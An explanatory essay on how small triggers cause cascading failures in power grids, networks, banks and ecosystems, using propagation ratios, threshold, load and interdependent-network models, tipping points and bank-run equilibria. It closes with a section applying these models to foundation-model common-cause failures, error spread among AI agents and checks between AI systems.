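# How small triggers cause cascading failures, and what this implies for advanced AI

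## What a cascading failure is

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down and makes other parts fail or become more likely to fail. The final damage can be far greater than the initial fault. On 13 November 2026 a technician installed one router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a flood of messages from it overwhelmed the network that carries radar and communications signals for US air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country, in the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Cascading failures can also happen in power grids, among banks that owe each other money, in bridges whose supports share a load, and in ecosystems that lose a species others depend on.

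Every cascade has four elements: a trigger, links that pass failure on, the prior state of the system, and something that stops it. Suppose a power line sags into an untrimmed tree and short-circuits. The short circuit is the trigger, the first fault or event in the chain. Protective equipment switches the line off, and the power it carried now flows through other lines, some of them far away. Those paths are the links. Whether the other lines can carry the extra power depends on how heavily loaded they already were, which is the prior state of the system. The cascade stops when the remaining lines have enough spare capacity, an operator cuts off some customers to save the rest, a circuit breaker acts, or no parts remain to fail. "Circuit breaker" here means any rule or device that halts activity or cuts links when a limit is crossed.

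The state of a system also changes how strong its links are. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) describes how this happens in a power grid. When a heavily loaded line fails, it releases more power for other lines to absorb and gives the network a larger jolt. The other lines have smaller margins, and the operators have fewer options and more stress. Each failure then weakens the grid further. This is why researchers keep asking whether the size of a disaster depends on the trigger or on the state of the system when the trigger occurs.

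Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, describes a cascade as a sequence in which each failed item shifts its load to nearby items. This definition fits power lines and bridge cables, but it fits less well when what spreads is a bad message, a false belief or a financial loss. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, define a cascade more broadly as a series of dependent failures that progressively weakens the system.

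### Coupling, slack and feedback

Tight coupling means parts depend on each other so closely in time and function that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Cars driving nose to tail at motorway speed are tightly coupled. When the first one brakes hard, the fourth driver has no time to avoid a crash.

Slack is the spare time, capacity or stock that lets a system absorb a fault. A traveller with two hours between trains will still catch the second if the first is a little late. If she has only six minutes, the same delay can make her miss the connection and lose the day. Slack looks like waste until something goes wrong, which is one reason organisations tend to trim it.

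Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. For example, a washing machine leaks, water drips into a light fitting on the floor below and blows a fuse, and the freezer loses power because it is on the same fuse. Whoever installed the washing machine was not thinking about the freezer. Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. Nose-to-tail traffic is tightly coupled, but everyone in it can see how an accident would happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on what happens when the two occur together.

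With positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, shoppers hear that a shop is short of flour, so they buy extra. The shelves empty, and more shoppers see this and buy extra too. "Positive" means only that the feedback reinforces the original change, and the results are often bad.

The last of these terms, a heavy tail, describes a distribution in which very large events are far more common than under an exponential or bell-shaped distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail, since it is not rare for one person to be ten thousand times as rich as another, while adult height has a light tail, since no adult is ten times as tall as another. The difference matters when budgeting for disasters. Dobson and colleagues define risk as probability multiplied by cost. If the distribution falls off exponentially, the probability of a blackout shrinks with size much faster than its cost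 grows, so large blackouts make up a negligible share of the total risk. If the distribution has a kind of heavy tail called a power law, in which each doubling of size divides the probability by the same factor, the rare large blackouts can account for as much of the risk as all the small ones, or more.

### Cascades and common-cause failures

Several parts can also fail together without any one of them causing the next to fail. *Dependent Failures* (2021), a course chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components are in a failed state at about the same time as a direct result of a shared cause. The word "direct" separates this from a cascade. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen favour a 1980 definition that explicitly requires the failures to be "first-in-line" and not the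 result of cascading. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, records that the term "common-cause failure" meant different things to different people, even though such failures were major contributors to the risk from nuclear power plants.

Common causes are dangerous because they can disable a component and its backup together. Suppose a pump fails one time in 100 and an identical pump stands ready as a backup. If the two fail independently, both are out one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a batch of contaminated oil or a mechanic who sets both gauges wrongly, both are out roughly one time in 1,000. A third pump of the same make would barely reduce that rate. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance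 among the usual shared causes, and gives such causes as one reason a classical reliability model can dangerously underestimate risk.

Common-cause failures and cascades therefore need different remedies. Variety helps against a common cause. For example, pumps can come from different makers and sit in different rooms, and software updates can reach some machines a week before the others. Variety does little against a cascade if the first pump's failure puts more work on the second than it can carry, whoever made it. Spare capacity, looser links between components and circuit breakers are the remedies for cascades. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu point out in a comparison of the two kinds of failure that both can disable several components at once or within a short time. An engineer can therefore easily mistake one for the other, and may spend money on a measure that does nothing.

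The two can also combine, as when a shared flaw knocks out five parts in the same minute and their loss overloads a sixth. Identical parts that share a weakness may also pass a failure along more readily than a mixed population would, because whatever broke one part is likely to break its neighbour.

### The propagation ratio

Engineers measure how readily failures spread with the propagation ratio, r, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The technical literature calls it the branching ratio and often writes it as λ. The mathematics is older than its use on power grids, and other researchers have applied it to family trees, cosmic rays and epidemics. It treats each failure as a parent and the failures it directly causes as its children, so r is the average number of children.

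Start with one trigger and count it as the first failure. On average it causes r failures, these cause r² more, those cause r³, and the expected total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. There is a quick way to add this up. Each child begins a cascade of its own with the same expected size as the whole, so if T is the expected total, then T = 1 + rT, which gives

T = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1.

The right-hand column of the table rests on the common assumption that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events.

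| r | Expected total number of failures | Chance that the trigger causes no further failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The expected total grows by eight failures between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, and by ninety over the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99. A system can therefore lose slack for years with little visible effect, then become fragile after losing only a little more. The right-hand column shows that even at r = 0.99, more than a third of all triggers cause no further failures, so an operator who has watched several faults pass harmlessly has learned little about the next one. The average of 100 comes from many cascades that stop almost at once and a few very large ones.

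When r is 1 or more, a cascade can grow until it runs out of parts to fail, though with r = 1.5 about 42% of single triggers still die out by luck in the first few steps. The heavy tail appears at the threshold, r = 1. Dobson and colleagues explain that at this point, for a very general class of such processes, the probability of a given total number of failures falls as a power law with exponent −1.5, so each doubling of the total divides the probability by about 2.8. Just below r = 1, the same pattern holds up to a certain size, beyond which cascades become exponentially rare. By their approximation, that size is around 190 failures for r = 0.9 and around 20,000 for r = 0.99.

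The expected total number of failures is also proportional to the size of the trigger. If the trigger knocks out five parts instead of one, the expected total is five times as large. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.98 has the same effect.

### One trigger, several outcomes

Dobson and colleagues model the contrast between trigger and state using 1,000 identical components. Each carries a random load and fails when that load passes a limit of 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every component's load, and so does each failure. They keep the disturbance the same and vary only the average starting load.

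At an average load of 0.6, where r is 0.5, the disturbance causes no failures in 61% of cases, and large cascades are exponentially rare. At 0.8, where r is 1, it causes no failures in 37% of cases, and cascade sizes follow a power law over part of their range. At 0.9, where r is 2, it causes no failures in 14% of cases and destroys all 1,000 components in 80%. Outcomes in between hardly ever occur, because any cascade that reaches an intermediate size goes on to destroy every component.

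The same small push can therefore be harmless or ruinous, and the load determines how likely each outcome is. Even at a fixed load, the outcome depends a good deal on chance, because the loads on individual parts vary randomly. Dobson and colleagues call the model, whose parts are all alike and all connected, much too simple to represent real blackouts in full, but it shows that the state of a system can matter this much. They also note that an operator who wants to keep r safely below 1 has to run less power through the grid every day to prevent something that may not happen for decades.

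The formula makes three assumptions that limit its use. It assumes that failures have independent effects, but real failures overlap, as when two broken power lines push their load on to the same neighbouring line. It assumes an unlimited number of parts, but a network of 50 machines cannot suffer 100 failures, whatever r is. It also assumes that r is constant, which is not true in the one place where engineers have measured it closely.

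Dobson and Carreras grouped 8,864 automatic line outages from ten years of a North American utility's records into cascades. They put successive outages in separate cascades if they were more than an hour apart, and in separate stages of the same cascade if they were more than a minute apart. The first stages contained 6,254 outages and the second stages 1,143, so r, the ratio of outages in one stage to those in the stage before, began at 0.18. It then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off near 0.75. The overall average of 0.29 gives the right total for the decade, about 1.4 outages for each initial one, but it greatly underestimates long cascades. If r had stayed at 0.29, the eleventh stages would have contained about 0.03 outages over the ten years, but the utility recorded 31. Each failure may have weakened the grid for the next, or the cascades that lasted that long may have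 been those that began on bad days, and the averages are consistent with either explanation.

Long cascades seem more likely in bad conditions. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, fitted a curve to similar records covering 14 years and estimated the chance that a cascade, once begun, runs to ten or more stages. It was 3.7% during storms and 0.4% otherwise. Part of that gap may be an artefact of grouping failures by time, because four lines brought down within an hour by separate gusts would look like a cascade even though the storm was their common cause. The estimate was also higher during hours of peak demand, at 1.0% against 0.4% at other times, and that comparison is less open to this objection.

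### Kinds of evidence

A ratio measured on one electricity network cannot simply be applied to a stock market or to a group of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems). Mathematical models can show which conditions are enough for a small trigger to bring down a large system, but not whether any real system meets them. Accident investigators trace real causes step by step, but they mostly study faults that ended badly rather than similar ones that stayed small. Outage records do include small failures, so they can show how often a fault grows, at least for the grids of the past few decades. Inquiries have also examined recent failures of automated systems, which are closer to AI in their speed and dependence on software.

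Experimenters can plant an error among a few AI agents and change one condition at a time, which gives good evidence about cause and effect in a small artificial setting. In simulated markets and military crises, researchers can watch AI systems make decisions that nobody would let them make for real, though the results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the scenario. For a catastrophe without precedent, researchers have only arguments and expert judgement. These can show what would have to be true for such a cascade to happen, and how much informed people disagree about it.

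## Network models of how failures spread

Network models specify which parts of a system can affect which others, and what it takes to make a part fail. The propagation ratio, which describes the whole system with one number, leaves out both. A network is a set of nodes, which may stand for power stations, banks or people, joined by links along which a failure can pass. Two nodes that share a link are neighbours. Many of the models use random networks, in which chance alone determines which nodes are linked, so the number of links varies from node to node around an average, k.

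Three families of model differ in what makes a node fail. In a threshold model, a node fails when enough of its neighbours have failed. In a load model, it fails when other failures shift more load onto it than it can carry. In a model of interdependent networks, a node in one network fails when it loses something that a second network supplies.

### Threshold models

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) used a model of this kind to study riots. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join a riot before they joined too. Instigators, who will riot alone, have a threshold of 0%. Cautious people may have thresholds of 80% or 90%, and Granovetter assigned a threshold of 100% to people who would never join.

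He illustrated the model with a crowd of 100 people. One person, the instigator, has a threshold of zero, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The instigator breaks a window, the second person joins, then the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the instigator riots alone, even though the trigger is the same and the two crowds' average thresholds are almost identical.

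Everyone in that crowd can see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead gives each node a limited set of neighbours. A node fails once the failed share of its neighbours reaches its threshold, and it never recovers. Watts also meant the model to apply to fashions and new technologies, where "failing" means adopting. Suppose every node has a threshold of 0.18. If one of a node's five neighbours fails, the failed share is 1/5 = 0.20, so the node fails too. A node with six neighbours would survive one failure, because the share would be only 1/6 ≈ 0.17. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can make it fail. With this threshold, nodes with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable.

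One failed node can start a large cascade only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Watts's condition for this is equivalent to a propagation ratio r above 1, where r is the average number of other vulnerable nodes that each vulnerable node brings down. With a threshold of 0.18, a vulnerable node has at most five links. One of them leads back to the neighbour that brought it down, so it can pass the failure to at most four others. For a random network with this threshold, r = k × q, where k is the mean number of links per node and q is the probability that a Poisson-distributed number with mean k is 3 or less.

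| Average links per node, k | q | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 43% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.34 |

Large cascades are therefore possible only when the average number of links per node is between just over one and a little under six. With fewer links, a failure soon has no connected nodes left to reach, and with more, most nodes have so many healthy neighbours that one failure has little effect on them. In Watts's simulations of 1,000 nodes, the range was 1.05 to 6.14 links, close to what the formula predicts for an unlimited network.

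At the lower edge, cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent −1.5, the same exponent that the propagation ratio gives at r = 1. At the upper edge, nearly every cascade dies within a few steps, but very rarely one spreads through the entire network. Watts ran 1,000 trials with an average of 6.14 links per node, and only one trigger produced a large cascade. Someone who had seen only the other 999 trials would have judged the network highly stable.

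The rare cascade is so large because nodes that can withstand one failed neighbour still fail when several neighbours have failed. Once the vulnerable nodes have failed, a node with six links may have two failed neighbours, a share of 0.33, which is enough to make it fail too. Its many links protected it when only one neighbour had failed, but they also connect it to more nodes that can fail.

The triggers in these trials were all single nodes, so they differed in position but not in size. Position can explain the difference in outcome because a cascade grows only if the first node belongs to the main vulnerable cluster or has a neighbour in it. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, a study that extends Watts's model, reports, however, that with enough initial failures a large cascade will occur whatever the threshold.

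Watts also varied how much nodes differed in their thresholds and number of links. Large cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when thresholds differ widely, because some nodes with many links also have low thresholds and readily pass failure on. Wide differences in the number of links make the network more resistant to random triggers, because the nodes that fail easily have few links. Watts had too little data on real cascades to say which distribution of cascade sizes fits which system.

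### Load models

In a load model, a failure can overload a node on the far side of the network. Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* assumes that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each step, along the shortest path between them. The load on a node is the number of these paths that run through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a safety margin, α, so a node with α = 0.2 can carry 20% more than usual. When a node fails, the traffic that ran through it takes the shortest remaining paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

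Motter and Lai removed a single node from networks of about 5,000 nodes. In networks where a few nodes had very many links, removing a random node did little harm, since it probably carried little traffic. When every node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing one of the busiest nodes cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, removing one of the busiest shrank the largest group of connected nodes by more than a fifth.

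In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred with margins as small as 5%, whichever node was removed. At the same margin, an uneven network with about the same average number of links shrank to less than a tenth of its size after losing a key node. In this model, the damage depends on how much traffic the removed node carried and how evenly load is spread across the network.

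In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter found that deliberately removing more nodes and links right after the first failure can drastically reduce the size of the cascade. This works in the model because removed nodes send and receive no traffic, which reduces the load on the rest. Grid operators do something similar when they cut off some customers to keep the power on for others.

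The model of 1,000 identical components in the previous section is CASCADE, from Dobson, Carreras and Newman's *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (2005). It has no network structure, because each failure adds the same load to every other component.

Position doesn't matter in CASCADE, so one can calculate r by hand. If the average load is 0.8, the loads are spread evenly between 0.6 and the failure limit of 1, a range of 0.4. One failure adds 0.0004 to each load, which pushes the top thousandth of that range over the limit. That is on average one component out of 1,000, so r = 1. At an average load of 0.6, the range is 0.8 and r is 0.5. At 0.9, the range is 0.2 and r is 2. As the average load rises, the loads are packed more closely below the limit, so the same extra load makes more components fail.

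Dobson and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes a queue at a counter. Customers arrive at random during an hour, and each takes a fixed time to serve. The number of failures corresponds to the number of customers the clerk serves before the queue first empties. The queue empties soon if service is quick, but it may last until closing time if, on average, another customer arrives while each one is being served.

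They also stress that "load" can mean anything that brings a part closer to failure, such as extra work for an operator. A related paper, *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004), shows how a partial safeguard reduces the spread of failures. If each failure would normally bring down r others on average, but each of those fails only with probability p, the propagation ratio drops to p × r. A safeguard that stops half of the secondary failures lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 0.8, so cascades that could have grown without limit die out instead.

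### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2010) models such a pair. Each node in network A depends on exactly one node in network B, and vice versa. A node can work only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works.

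The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail, along with their partners in B. This cuts small clusters off from the rest of A, and the nodes in them stop working. Their partners in B then stop too, which cuts off more clusters in B and stops the partners of those nodes in A. The failure passes back and forth until no more clusters are cut off or no working nodes are left.

A short calculation shows how much damage the pair can take. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and s the share that still work at the end. In a random network, a node has on average ks links to working nodes, and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−ks). A node in a single network needs to survive the initial damage and to have at least one such link, so

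s = p(1 − e^(−ks)).

A node in the coupled pair needs such a link for itself and another for its partner, so

s = p(1 − e^(−ks))².

Writing z for ks turns these into kp = z/(1 − e^(−z)) for the single network and kp = z/(1 − e^(−z))² for the pair. For positive z, the right-hand side of the single-network equation is always above 1, and it approaches 1 as z shrinks to zero. The right-hand side for the pair never falls below 2.4554, which it reaches at z = 1.2564. If kp is smaller than the relevant value, the only solution is s = 0 and the main cluster vanishes. A single network therefore collapses when p falls below 1/k, and a coupled pair when p falls below 2.4554/k. (The abstract of the preprint prints 2.445, but the equations in it give 2.4554.)

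With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. At that point, the share of the pair's nodes that still work drops abruptly from about 31% to zero. A single network with the same initial damage would keep about 54% of its nodes. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes how a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage grows, while a coupled pair breaks down abruptly.

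The collapse can be hard to recognize while it is happening. Suppose 40% of the nodes fail at the start, slightly more than the pair can withstand. In Buldyrev and colleagues' equations, the share of nodes still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43% and 39% over the first three stages. It then falls by less than three percentage points at each of the next nine stages, which could easily look like a system settling down. After the twelfth stage, 22% of the nodes still work, but the next three stages reduce that to 18%, 11% and zero. If only 35% had failed at the start, the pair would have settled with 46% of its nodes working.

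Buldyrev and colleagues also found that an uneven spread of links across nodes, which helps a single network withstand random failures, makes coupled networks more vulnerable to them. In a single network, a few very well-connected nodes hold the network together. In a coupled pair, a well-connected node may depend on a partner with only one or two links, and it fails when that partner gets cut off. Such weak partners are common in uneven networks because, for a fixed average number of links, having a few nodes with very many links means that many others have very few.

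### Whether more links protect or endanger

In Watts's model, adding links first makes large cascades possible and then prevents them. Motter and Lai found that extra links reduce the damage, though cost limits how many a real network can have. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model of two interdependent networks, the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial failure to avoid collapse is 2.4554/k, where k is the average number of links per node within each network. This threshold falls as k rises, so extra links inside each network protect the pair, while the dependence links between the networks make it fragile. The number of links is therefore of little use in predicting how failures spread unless we also know what passes along them.

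Economists studying banks that lend to each other have argued about this for longer. Suppose a bank has lent 100 in equal amounts to several other banks and has capital of 18 to absorb losses. If it has lent to five banks and one defaults and repays nothing, it loses 20 and fails, but if it has lent to six, it loses about 17 and survives. This is the earlier example with threshold 0.18, expressed in money.

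Gai and Kapadia built a model of this kind in *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), a Bank of England working paper. They found what they call a robust-yet-fragile tendency, meaning that contagion may be unlikely but can have extremely widespread effects when it happens. In an earlier draft, Gai also found that greater connectivity makes widespread default less likely, which resembles the upper edge of Watts's range. Gai and Kapadia use their result to explain why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to what followed.

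*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links make a banking system more stable when shocks are small and more fragile when they are large. An invented example shows why. Twenty banks each have capital of 5, and one collapses, leaving its creditors with a loss of either 57 or 114. A bank fails if it loses more than its capital, and it passes the rest of the loss to its own creditors. If the other 19 banks share the first loss equally, each loses 3 and survives, but if the loss is 114, each loses 6 and they all fail. If the creditors are instead four banks linked only to one another, and they share the loss equally, all four fail in either case but the other 15 lose nothing.

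| Who lends to whom | Further failures after a loss of 57 | Further failures after a loss of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank lends only to the next, in a ring | 11 | 19 |
| Two separate groups of ten, all linked within each group | 9 | 9 |
| All 20 banks linked | 0 | 19 |

If all the banks lend to each other, a loss of 57 costs each creditor 3, and no other bank fails. A loss of 114 costs each creditor 6, and every bank fails. The other 19 banks have only 95 of capital between them, so spreading the loss among them no longer protects them. In the ring, the losses bring down one bank after another. The two separate groups do worse than the fully linked system after the smaller loss, but after the larger loss ten banks survive because they have no links to the failing group. Anyone choosing between these patterns has to guess which size of shock to prepare for, and dense links will always look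 better if only small shocks have occurred so far.

The survey *Financial Contagion and Network Structure* (Abduraimova, 2017) similarly lists empirical studies in which extra links reduce contagion in some cases and increase it in others, depending on the size of the shock and the capital of the banks. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2011) also discusses how one institution's default affects the prices of assets that others hold, so a bank can suffer losses from an institution it has never lent to. The survey *Systemic Risk, Contagion* says researchers still need to better understand how network structure affects systemic risk, and calls for models that use more data on real networks.

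### Where the models part from real power grids

Motter and Lai applied their model to a map of the western US power grid with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. The model assumes that power follows the shortest paths, but electricity divides among all the available routes according to the laws of circuits. Dobson and colleagues note that voltage, protective equipment and operators' decisions also affect how a failure spreads.

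In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested whether a power grid's vulnerability can be judged from its map of connections alone. They simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid, and compared two measures based only on connections with the blackout sizes produced by a model of cascading failure. The connection measures and the blackout model both showed that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures. But in individual cases the connection measures agreed only mildly with blackout size, and the kind of attack that appeared most harmful depended on the measure. They concluded that measures based on connections alone can mislead. A grid operator choosing which substation to reinforce needs results that are accurate for individual cases as well as for general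 trends.

A similar objection applies to interdependent networks. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali and colleagues, 2017) compares a model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues with more detailed models of a power grid and its communications system. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the system less vulnerable. A communications network lets operators see an overload and respond before it spreads, a benefit the simpler model leaves out. Korkali and colleagues conclude that connecting networks with complementary abilities helps if something limits how failures pass between them.

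Buldyrev and colleagues assume that a node stops working as soon as its partner in the other network does. The assumption doesn't hold for a substation that keeps running on its last settings when it loses contact with the control room, or for a telephone exchange with batteries. The abrupt collapse they found still holds for systems with strict, mutual dependence, but engineers who know the equipment need to judge whether a given pair of networks fits that description.

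### AI built on a few foundation models

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply this theory to AI. Their main concern is foundation models, large AI models that other developers adapt for many products. A minor defect in a foundation model can appear in every product built on it, and an attack that works on one product may also work on others with a similar design. They add that AI systems increasingly connect to outside infrastructure, and they regard how interconnected a system is as central to judging its risk. An AI system in a closed setting probably poses a less severe risk.

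They therefore recommend that regulators act early and at sufficient scale, adapt rules as conditions change, and accept less complete evidence before acting. They reason that when harm spreads through a connected system, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burdens of early action often only add up. They compare this to a pandemic, where border closures work best before anyone has full information.

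The argument is strong if r is above 1 and much weaker if it is below. Over five stages, the number of new failures grows more than sevenfold if r is 1.5 but shrinks to about 3% of its initial value if r is 0.5, in which case a regulator who waits for better evidence loses little. Kolt and colleagues don't estimate r or any comparable quantity for AI systems. They think regulators need studies of interconnectedness, feedback and cascades in specific settings before setting such risk thresholds in practice, and they leave those studies to future work.

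Their main example is also a common-cause failure. If a bank's chatbot, a hospital's booking system and a law firm's drafting tool all use the same foundation model and all misread the same date format, they fail together without affecting each other. Network models of contagion do not describe this case. The important measure is how often products built on the same model fail on the same input, compared with products built on different models. If products that share a model fail together much more often, using a variety of models would help, but adding spare capacity would not.

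In a true cascade, one AI system's failure causes another's, for example when an AI agent passes a false statement to other agents that act on it. Watts's model would apply if each agent reads several sources and adopts a claim only when a large enough share of them make it. With a threshold of 0.18 and an average of six sources, r is 0.91 and large cascades do not occur. If a single false message is enough to make an agent adopt the claim, however many other sources it reads, the claim spreads like an infection. In the same network, r then rises to 6, and every extra link raises it further. Experiments on groups of AI agents have begun to measure whether agents respond to the share of bad messages or to a single one.

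Checks between systems reduce r as Dobson and colleagues' formula describes. In the worse case, where r = 6, a check that stops 80% of false messages lowers r to 1.2, and one that stops 90% lowers it to 0.6. Cascades can grow only if r is above 1, so this modest difference in the check determines whether they can grow. To estimate a check's effect, developers would need records of the errors it caught and missed, and of where each error went next.

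Load models apply when an AI service goes down and its customers switch to competitors. The risk that the failure spreads depends on how much spare capacity the other providers have relative to the largest provider's traffic. Suppose one provider handles half of all requests and two others handle a quarter each. If the largest fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each must handle double its usual load. If there were ten equal providers and one failed, the load on each of the others would rise by only about 11%.

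AI systems and infrastructure may also depend on each other. Kolt and colleagues mention that AI systems might control the water supply that cools the data centres AI systems run on. Applying Buldyrev and colleagues' result would require knowing what share of the water system cannot run without the AI, what share of the AI cannot run without that water, and how long each can run without the other. The water system might last a week if staff can run its control room by hand, or only minutes if they cannot.

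All of these measurements depend on knowing who relies on whom. Bank regulators have often lacked that information, so some researchers assumed that banks spread their loans as evenly as the totals allowed. According to Abduraimova, one of the main empirical findings is that this method underestimates the risk of contagion. An analyst who knew only the market shares of AI companies and guessed their connections to customers in the same way could make the same mistake.

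## Models of unstable equilibria

Network models describe how a failure spreads from part to part. Other models treat the whole system as resting in a balance, or equilibrium, and show how hard a push it can take and still return. If you tilt a chair slightly onto its back legs and let go, it drops back onto all four. If you tilt it past its balance point, it falls over. The chair has two stable equilibria, standing up and lying on the floor. The balance point between them is an unstable equilibrium, from which any small movement grows instead of dying out.

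### The fold

Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, use a simple equation for a system of this kind:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

Here x is the state of the system, such as the size of a population or the output of an economy, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term a stands for slowly changing outside conditions. The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero, which for a = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. If x is slightly above 0, the right-hand side is positive and x rises to 1, while from slightly below 0 it falls to −1. A system resting at −1 therefore returns there after a push of 0.9, but a push of 1.1 sends it to 1.

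As a rises, the lower stable point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet at a = 0.385 and disappear, leaving the upper state as the only equilibrium. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, and most other people call it a tipping point.

| a | Push needed to tip the system from its lower state | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by half |
|---|---|---|
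| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

A push of 0.2 is harmless in the first two rows but causes the system to collapse in the third. Someone who saw only the push and the collapse would blame the push, although most of the change happened earlier, as *a* gradually increased.

Reversing the last increase in a does not restore the lower state. Suppose a rises from 0.38 to 0.39, so that the lower state disappears and x jumps from about −0.6 to almost 1.2. If a then returns to 0.38, x hardly moves, because the upper state is stable there too. It drops back only when a falls below −0.385. This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis, and it means that recovery requires a much larger change in a than prevention would have.

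### Large systems connected at random

The fold describes a single quantity. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), the ecologist Robert May considered many quantities that affect one another. Most ecologists then believed that a complex web of species would absorb the loss of one species more easily than a simple web. May meant his paper partly as a polemic against that belief, according to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026).

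He imagined n species in equilibrium, each of which would return to its normal numbers at a rate d if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For large n, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

d > σ√(nC)

and almost certainly unstable if the right-hand side is larger. More species, more connections and stronger effects all make instability more likely. If d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the limit is 40 species.

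The product nC is the average number of species that directly affect each species, and in this example it cannot exceed four if the system is to remain stable. Under the formula, a system can therefore grow without limit and stay stable if each part keeps only three connections. Growth eventually makes the system unstable if each new part connects to a fixed share of the others.

Ecologists have objected for decades that May's model is random and real ecosystems are not. When foxes eat rabbits, for example, the foxes benefit and the rabbits are harmed. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, built this pattern of opposite effects into the model and found that the limit in the example rises from 40 species to 304. The effects partly cancel because more rabbits lead to more foxes, which lead to fewer rabbits. In the published version, they also showed that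 mutual help and competition between species make a system less stable than predation does. When two species help each other, a rise in one raises the other, which raises the first again.

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* analyses 116 real food webs (maps of what eats what) and finds no relationship between stability and the number of species, the share of possible connections present or the variation in connection strength. Thorne (2026) concludes in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* that the useful question is which structures let a system stay stable as it grows. May's formula still serves as a baseline. It shows that size and connection alone do not make a system stable, so anyone who believes that a large system is stable should be able to identify what stabilises it.

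### Bank runs

A bank lends money for years but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and that a change in expectations alone can move a healthy bank from the good one to the bad one.

In the example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007), a hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. Twenty-five of them will need their money at an early date, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank puts the money into projects that return $2 per dollar at a later date, or only $1 if it stops them early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 do so, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the remaining 75 depositors $1.81. Since this is more than the $1.28 they would get by withdrawing early,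 they wait.

Their decision changes if they expect others to withdraw.

| Early withdrawals that a depositor expects | Amount left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

People who don't need their money early should wait if they expect withdrawals to stay below 56.25% of deposits, because waiting is then worth more than the early $1.28. If they expect withdrawals above that level, they should withdraw at once. If everyone reasons this way, all 100 depositors try to withdraw, and the bank fails because it owes $128 and can raise only $100. The belief that the bank will survive and the belief that it will fail are therefore both self-fulfilling. The 56.25% threshold corresponds to the chair's balance point.

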